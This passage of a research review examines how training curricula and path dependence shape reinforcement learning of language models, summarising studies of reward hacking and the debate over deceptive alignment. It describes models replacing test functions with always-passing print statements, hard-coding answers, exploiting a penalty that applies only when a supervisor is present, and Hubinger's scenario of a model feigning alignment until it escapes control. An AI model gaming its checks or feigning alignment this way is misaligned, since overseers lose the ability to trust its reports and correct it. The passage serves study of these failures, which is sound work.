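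| All three kinds | Solved | A search that carried over |

In the two failed mixtures, the training reward leveled off near 0.5, the reward for solving every easy graph and no hard one. On the easy graphs, the model earned reward for tricks that work only there. Trying two branches is a complete search when the graph has only two. When each branch has only two nodes, the answer is already in the list and the model never has to backtrack.

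Mixing all the difficulties worked without anyone knowing which examples were useful, but that mixture included the five-by-five graphs, so the result doesn't show that a mixture of only unsuitable examples would work. All the runs used one small model and stopped after at most 1,000 updates or 24 hours, so a failed mixture might have succeeded with more training.

DELTA's programming curricula gave a similar result. Two problem families of similar difficulty prepared a model very differently for the same target. An easier task helps if the simplest way to solve it is also part of solving the harder one.

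### How a mix of difficulties can order itself

The graph experiment mixed easy and hard problems from the start, with no schedule, and the model learned the easy ones first. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains how this order can arise and why progress sometimes stalls.

In one study, a model has to apply $L$ operations in the right order to reach a final state. It gets a reward of 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise. The model can already apply any single operation almost perfectly, but it has to learn which operation in the prompt to use next.

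Write $\Delta$ for the margin by which the right next state is more likely than an unrelated wrong one. Apart from a small chance of a lucky guess, the expected reward on problems of length $L$ is about $\Delta^L$, and the training signal is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

Because of the factor $\Delta^L$, long problems give almost no training signal at first. With a margin of $\Delta = 0.9$, the model solves about 59% of five-step problems but only 0.5% of 50-step ones. The factor $1-\Delta$ shrinks the signal again as the model masters a length.

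Practice on short problems also improves the margin on longer ones, because the model uses the same skill to pick the next operation. If the next length is close enough, its signal becomes noticeable while the model is still learning from the shorter problems, and progress passes smoothly from one length to the next. If the next length is much greater, the model has almost nothing left to learn from the shorter problems before the longer ones give a noticeable signal. Reward on the longer problems then plateaus near zero for a long time while the remaining weak signal slowly improves the skill, and it jumps once those problems start to give a noticeable signal of their own.

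Huang and colleagues prove this for mixtures in which each length is $R$ times the one before. Let $d$ be the number of possible states and $C$ a constant that describes how strongly the model favors the right result of a single operation. Apart from shared factors, the plateau lasts on the order of $d^{\,C-1}$ updates when $R$ is large. When $R$ is moderate, it lasts at most

$$d^{\,C-1-C^2/(C+R)}.$$

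With $C=10$, the exponent is 9 when gaps are large and at most about 0.7 when each length is double the last. "Large" means a ratio that grows with the problem size, so the theorem gives no cutoff that a developer could apply to a dataset.

For simplicity, the proof assumes that the model has a single layer, the gradients are exact, and hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. The most important assumption here is that wrong sequences of operations almost never lead to the right final state, so success is nearly always evidence of the intended method. The proof therefore does not cover shortcuts like the ones that spoiled two of the graph mixtures.

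Huang and colleagues first tested the prediction on a small model with 96 states. When trained on one length at a time, the model learned 5-step problems but made almost no progress on 15-step or 45-step problems. When trained on a mixture of all three, it made progress on 5 steps, then 15, then 45. With a mixture of only 5 and 35 steps, performance on the 35-step problems stayed near zero throughout, so that run showed the plateau but not the jump.

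They also trained Qwen models to multiply numbers of equal length. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned three- and four-digit multiplication when it trained on either alone, but its accuracy on five-digit multiplication stayed at zero for 1,000 updates. In mixtures with small gaps, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy rose quickly at one length after another. In mixtures with large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the middle length rose only after a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout.

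Digit counts understate how much harder six-digit multiplication is than three-digit multiplication. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the written method takes nine single-digit products, while multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36. A developer who wants a smooth mixture should therefore measure how often the model succeeds at each level instead of relying on digit count.

### What would an easier version of checking be?

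An easier multiplication problem is a shorter one. For self-checking, problems the model can nearly always solve are probably the wrong choice of easier task, although they are the obvious one.

Suppose a share $q$ of the model's first drafts are right. Checking and revising fixes a share $f$ of the wrong drafts and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. It raises accuracy only if

$$(1-q)f>qs.$$

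If a model fixes 10% of its wrong drafts when it checks them, and 20% of its drafts are right, checking improves accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 40% of the right ones. That limit falls to 10% when half the drafts are right, and to about 0.5% when 95% are right. Easier problems therefore make the initial drop in reward larger unless the model also gets much better at leaving right answers alone. When 95% of drafts are right, answering without checking already earns an average reward of 0.95, and perfect checking could add only 0.05.

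The best practice problems are hard to answer and easy to check, like the Countdown puzzles. Very hard problems don't help, because the model may be unable to fix any of its mistakes.

Developers can also simplify the check. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) used supervised training to teach very small models either to judge their steps with a yes or no or to verify them in detail. On multiplication problems like those in training, the yes-or-no check helped the models with 1 and 4 million parameters more. The detailed check helped a 16-million-parameter model on harder problems unlike those in training. The paper concludes that the length of a check should suit the model's capacity.

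A backward curriculum for checking could start with drafts in which the error is marked, so the model only has to repair it. Later drafts would contain unmarked errors, and finally the model would check its own work. Prefixes cut from polished correct solutions wouldn't work, since they contain no errors to find. The practice set would also need correct drafts from early on. Otherwise the model could earn full reward by changing every draft, much as the coder trained only on buggy programs came to call every program buggy.

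### What would an easier version of honesty be?

In the bluffing experiments, an easier task could help directly. If bugs are obvious, the model finds counterexamples more often, and the honest verdict earns more than the bluff without any change in the reward. But easy programs may also be mostly correct. With three correct programs for every buggy one, the pull toward "correct" would be about three times as strong as with equal numbers. Under Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, the payoff ratio at which honesty increases from the first update would then rise from about 2 to about 4 for their code models. An easy training set for honesty therefore needs many buggy programs whose bugs are obvious.

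Refusal has a similar problem. Plainly worded harmful requests are easy to recognize, but a model can do so from single words, much as the graph model looked up the endpoint in the list.

No published experiment seems to have varied task difficulty while measuring how much reward the shortcut gets at each level. The closest is *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), which combined a task curriculum with a reward for abstaining. It gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model harder conversations only after the model's performance passed a threshold.

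| Threshold for moving on | Task score | Abstention score | Updates until the final stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 58.8 | 23.0 | – |
| No curriculum | 63.2 | 57.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40.9 | 47.6 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 71.9 | 68.4 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 72.2 | 66.4 | 470 |
| 1.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 | over 1,000 |

The curriculum improved both scores with a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, the model moved on too soon and ended with a lower task score than before training. The timing therefore matters, but these results don't show whether easy conversations taught the model when to abstain or only made it better at the task.

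Two other papers give reasons to doubt that a model gets better at checking just by getting better at easy tasks. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies models that grade their own answers during training. Without safeguards, such a model came to approve nearly everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 updates. The paper suggests that a model may be most overconfident about the answers it finds easiest to produce. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that models with higher task scores tended to be worse at judging reasoning step by step (a correlation of −0.53), although they became better at judging final answers. Neither paper compares easy with hard practice problems.

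Bottman and Oblomkov's logic task would allow a direct test. Honesty did not survive in any of their three runs on three-level problems when it started at a payoff ratio of 0.92. Under the same reward, the success rate of 0.77 on two-level problems gives a ratio of 1.07, which is above the threshold. Researchers could train a model on two-level problems first, then switch to three-level ones while keeping the reward unchanged. A control group would spend the first phase under the lottery, which rewards honest verdicts but not better proofs. If only the models trained with the checker stayed honest after the switch, the easier problems would have helped by building skill, not just by making the honest verdict a habit.

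## Does learning a shortcut first block the intended behavior?

The order of training tasks can help a model learn the full behavior, but a model that finds a shortcut early may never practice the intended behavior enough to earn more from it. Training is path-dependent when two runs with the same model and reward end in different behavior because of what the model learned first in each. Both runs can end with the same reward, in which case reward curves won't reveal the difference. The generous-then-cut schedule for honesty relied on path dependence, since models trained on it stayed honest under a reward that left other models mostly bluffing.

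Once a model learns a shortcut, it tries the intended behavior less often, so training has fewer attempts to reinforce. The shortcut also raises the average reward, which an attempt must exceed to be reinforced. Suppose the shortcut earns 0.8, a clumsy version of the intended behavior 0.5 and a skilled version 1.0. While the model's average reward is 0.3, a clumsy attempt exceeds it by 0.2, so the optimizer reinforces it and the model gets more practice. Once the model has mastered the shortcut, the average is close to 0.8, so the same attempt falls about 0.3 short and the optimizer makes it rarer. The model could have avoided this reward valley by practicing the intended behavior before it found the shortcut.

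A skilled attempt would still earn more than the average. Under GRPO, a single skilled attempt in a group of shortcuts gets a large advantage, even though it earns only 0.2 more. The model can therefore abandon the shortcut if it samples skilled attempts, although this can be slow when it has learned a mediocre action well. If the shortcut earned more than the skilled version, switching would not increase the model's reward, and the order of learning would mainly affect how soon the model adopts the shortcut.

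### Agents that lock into an exploit

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid games. Each model earns an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models get stuck exploiting the observed reward before they discover the intended behavior. Three of the games show that this can happen for different reasons.

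In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained agents instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow, which earned the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. A much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game had a nearly perfect hidden score but an observed reward of only 24. The paper gives a maximum observed reward of about 50, but that estimate probably comes from the original game, which had longer episodes. Even with better exploration, the trained models would therefore have gained little reward by switching to laps.

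In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way, but the reward is misspecified because the short path earns more when the supervisor is absent. A prompt that encouraged the model to consider unexplored regions delayed this exploit but did not prevent it.

Island Navigation is the best example of a missed opportunity, because its observed reward and hidden score are the same. The agent loses a point at every step and ends with about 45 points if it goes straight to the goal. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and so loses fewer points than wandering around. At 14 billion parameters, only one of three runs learned to reach the goal. These runs used the same model and reward, and their results differed by chance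 rather than because of a planned difference in the order of learning.

Giving separate credit to individual steps didn't help in Island Navigation or Absent Supervisor. A small entropy bonus didn't remove the exploits, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. But Çağatan and Zhao sampled only four rollouts per group, so a behavior with a 1% probability would appear in about one group in 25. They didn't report runs with larger groups or runs starting from a model that already sometimes reached the goal, so it isn't clear how hard the water habit would be to break.

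### When the easy behavior comes first

Whether an early habit interferes with learning a harder behavior depends partly on whether the habit is also a step toward that behavior. *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma et al., 2025) tested both situations using response formats. The easiest format only required a box around the final answer. The next also required answer tags, and the hardest required a section of written reasoning before the answer.

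When a response in the hardest format also satisfied the easier ones, models learned the formats from easiest to hardest. According to the paper's introduction, they never learned the hardest one, but according to its results, the reward for that format rose last. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models learn the formats in order than that learning an easier format permanently blocks a harder one. When the hardest format earned four times as much reward as the easiest, models still learned the easiest first, and the other two then improved together.

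In another version, a response could satisfy only one of three formats, and all three earned the same reward. Every run settled on the easiest format, and the models lost no reward by staying there.

A looser reward also accepted answers with no written reasoning. All six models then stopped writing out their reasoning. In 21 of 24 comparisons, they were less accurate than models that had to reason before answering. If correct answers also earned reward in these runs, as the paper's discussion implies, the models ended up earning less reward than they could have.

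The models could adopt this shortcut only when the KL penalty was weak enough to let them move away from the starting model. With a penalty of 0.1, the model learned it, but with a penalty of 0.3, the model kept writing longer responses and received less reward. A strong penalty can therefore protect against a shortcut that the starting model rarely uses, but it would hold back an equally rare intended behavior just as much.

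### Retreating from a hack and returning to it

A model can also abandon a shortcut and later return to it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested it. Training went through the same phases in all five seeds for both models.

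| Updates | What the models did |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | Rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own code failed |
| 10 to 25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success |
| After 25 | Replaced the tests with print statements that always passed |

The hack also had more than one part. Rewriting the tests earned nothing extra unless the new tests passed, and the early failures made the models less likely to try it. Within a few dozen updates, they still learned to rewrite the tests so that they passed.

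To find out why the models returned to hacking, Wu and Tang gave them easier problems. Phi-4-mini, the 4-billion-parameter model, then kept solving problems and never returned to hacking, while the weaker Llama model did. Phi would have earned at least as much reward by hacking, because fake tests that always pass earn full reward on every problem. It seems to have kept solving problems because it learned to do so before it found a hack that worked. Path dependence can therefore protect the intended behavior too, at least for the length of a run.

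In a further experiment, Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to hacking sooner. The limit reduced how strongly training reinforced correct solutions but didn't change their reward, so how quickly a model learns the intended behavior matters as well as how much that behavior is rewarded.

A model can learn the intended behavior first and still lose it to a shortcut. In the study that introduced directional alignment, Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. Its accuracy without the loophole rose to 50.5%, then fell to 19% after one pass through the data and to zero after two. The training reward had reached about 0.9 by then, so the shortcut produced far more reward than the model's honest solutions ever had. The researchers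 then repeated the run but kept only the parts of each update that matched the main directions of change from a short period of clean training. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 53% after two passes.

### One starting model, many outcomes

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how much the training setup affects when models start hacking. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, in 325 runs. One loophole let the model write its own test function, as in Wu and Tang's experiment. Another let it earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. They defined the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half of the rollouts hacked.

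A starting model that hacked more often didn't always reach the onset sooner. For the same starting model, the timing of the onset changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. More rollouts could make the onset earlier, because a rare hack was then more likely to appear and be reinforced.

Putting the easy problems first led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders. Wu and Tang found that easier problems kept one model honest, but they made the whole training set easier, while an easy-first curriculum leaves the hard problems for the end. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva suggest that correct solutions then become rare and compete little with the hacks. Mixing hard problems with ones the model can solve may be safer than saving the hard ones for last.

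They also built a simulator of the training process. For each problem, it tracks the probability that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else, and estimates how each outcome affects the model's behavior on other problems. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the small model, they used it to predict the larger model's typical onset with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of each setup.

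The researchers then used the simulator to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking. In real training runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. The share of rollouts that solved the problem honestly before hacking began was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Hacking may still take over eventually, since it earns full reward even on problems the model can't solve, but the delay gives developers more training on honest solutions before they have to stop the run.

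### Closing the loophole afterwards

If an early shortcut blocks the intended behavior, the model should still fail to learn that behavior after the shortcut stops earning reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) test this most directly in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One let the model return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The hacking rate reached a sustained 25% at about update 164. At about update 180, when the rate was 40%, they copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards.

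| Reward after update 180 | Share of rollouts that hacked |
| --- | --- |
| Two of the three loopholes closed | 49% to 61% used the remaining one after 60 updates |
| Complete tests | Fell to 6% within 20 updates, then to 3% |
| Complete tests for 80 updates, then the original tests | Rose from 3% to 25% in 22 updates |
| Random reward | 4% to 7% |

With complete tests, the share of solutions that passed both sets of tests recovered to nearly 49%, about as high as the model's pass rate on the complete tests had been before hacking took over. The shortcut therefore didn't permanently block the intended behavior. But Beigi and colleagues don't report a run that used complete tests from the start, so learning the shortcut first may still have left the model less skilled than it would otherwise have been.

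The hack also came back about seven times as fast as it had first appeared. Some of that speed may come from the 3% of rollouts that still contained the hack, which gave the optimizer examples to reinforce right away. A model that had trained for just as long without ever hacking would be a better comparison.

The researchers also showed the model a fixed set of examples of hacked code and asked whether the code was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Training with complete tests left the model's ability to answer these questions almost unchanged, even though it had nearly stopped hacking. Under the random reward, this ability declined toward its original level.

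Closing only some loopholes worked much less well, because the model switched to the one left open. In simulations of how societies amend their rules, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward itself. Many patches blocked only the visible form of an exploit, and later attempts often used the same mechanism more subtly.

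Some shortcuts also depend on a cue. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models trained with a prompt that described a loophole learned to exploit it nearly every time. They almost stopped when the researchers removed that description, with no further training, so a test without the cue would have missed the shortcut.

Order can matter even when the model's parameters don't change. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a record of the earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. The models often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. The record of earlier games is enough to explain this, so repeated cheating in one long session isn't evidence that training made the cheating hard to undo.

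### Would a model behave well only to serve other goals?

Path dependence also matters in a dispute over deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model might cooperate until it has escaped the developers' control. In training it would earn the same reward as a model that sincerely wants what the developers want, so the reward alone can't determine which kind of model training produces.

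In the edited talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that deception is the likely result whether or not training is path-dependent. He assumes that training becomes so demanding that a model can perform well only if it understands exactly what the developers want.

Hubinger expects that, if training is path-dependent, a model will start with rough goals that usually work. For example, an agent that should collect a coin may learn to run to the right if the coin is always there. As training gets harder, the model comes to understand what the developers want, but its goals still match that only roughly. Training could close this gap by correcting the goals or by making the model aim at whatever the developers want, but both require many precise changes. Hubinger thinks it is easier to turn the rough goals into long-term ones. A model that wants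 to run to the right forever, and understands how training works, has a reason to do what the developers want for now. Its performance then no longer depends on its real goals, so training does little to correct them.

If training isn't path-dependent, it arrives at much the same solution whatever the model learned first. Hubinger argues that this solution will tend to be simple. Many long-term goals would motivate a model to play along, and some are very simple to specify, while the developers' actual aims may be complex. A deceptive model must do extra reasoning to work out that it should cooperate, but Hubinger regards this as a real but weak disadvantage, because developers favor models that generalize well over ones that compute as little as possible.

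Critics reply that deceptive alignment itself requires several properties at once. The model has to pursue goals, care about what happens after the current training episode, understand what the developers want, and know that it is in training. If it has a long-term goal but doesn't know it is in training, it has no reason to pretend to be aligned, and the goal may distract it from the current task. Knowing it is in training doesn't give it a reason to pretend either, unless it has a long-term goal that pretending would serve. Even then, a slightly longer-term goal isn't enough, because the model has to value what it could do after training more than what it gives up until then.

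Critics also expect the properties to appear in a safer order. Models learn about human instructions and ethics from text before developers train them to pursue goals. Training could then tie the model's goals directly to what it already understands, so deception would not improve its performance. If its understanding is slightly wrong, the model pursues the wrong goal without deception, and further training can correct it.

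The claim that no part pays off alone is weaker than it looks. Knowledge of training can help a model answer questions about machine learning or plan its work, and developers may reward long-term planning for its own sake. Training could therefore build up the full combination gradually, through parts that are useful for other reasons. The remaining question is whether a model acquires long-term goals before training ties its goals to what the developers want. The reply also applies mainly to the path-dependent half of Hubinger's argument. If training reaches the simplest solution whatever route it takes, it doesn't matter whether the steps along one route pay off.

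The experiments on reward hacking offer some evidence on each side. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, the model could judge whether code was correct by about update 27, predict what the tests would accept by about update 47, and explain how to exploit them by about update 103, but it began sustained hacking only at about update 164. So the parts of a harmful strategy can develop before the strategy becomes common. However, judging code also helps a model write correct code, hacking earned reward immediately, and nothing in the experiment required a goal that outlasted the episode.

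Hubinger also predicts that retraining a deceptive model would mostly teach it to hide better, since becoming more cautious is a smaller change than acquiring new goals. Hacking returned quickly after the loophole reopened, which fits the weaker claim that a behavior can stop while the ability remains. This doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, because a model that follows the current reward would do the same. Beigi and colleagues also cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and others found that safety training could make a model better at recognizing when to misbehave without removing the behavior. That is evidence that deception can persist, but the researchers had deliberately trained the models to deceive.

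At least one of the required properties is no longer hypothetical. Hubinger assumed that language models of the time didn't know they were in training, but Beigi and colleagues cite later studies in which capable models recognized tests and adapted to them. But none of the experiments described here shows a model acquiring a long-term goal because playing along improved its training reward. The two sides disagree most about this step, which remains untested.

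### Cheating rates across models

Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested tool-using agents built on models that newer ones have since surpassed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, while GPT-4o cheated 0.9% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%. These rates don't show whether a model learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating more than honest work, because it rewarded both equally, or because the model found a shortcut before it could do the task.

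*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that differences between models can also come from prompts, architecture or the choice of tasks. Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. *EvalSafetyGap* gives a rate of the behavior of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant of it tuned with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning increased the behavior, but doesn't show how.

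The same uncertainty would apply to a failure of honesty, such as a model often not mentioning an obstacle that blocked its work, like a missing file. Developers with access to the training graders could narrow down the cause by scoring two versions of the same answer, one that mentions the obstacle and one that omits it. If the version that mentions it scores lower, the reward is misspecified. If both score the same, the reward favors neither. If the version that mentions it scores higher, the developers could check whether earlier versions of the model ever reported obstacles often enough for training to reinforce the habit.
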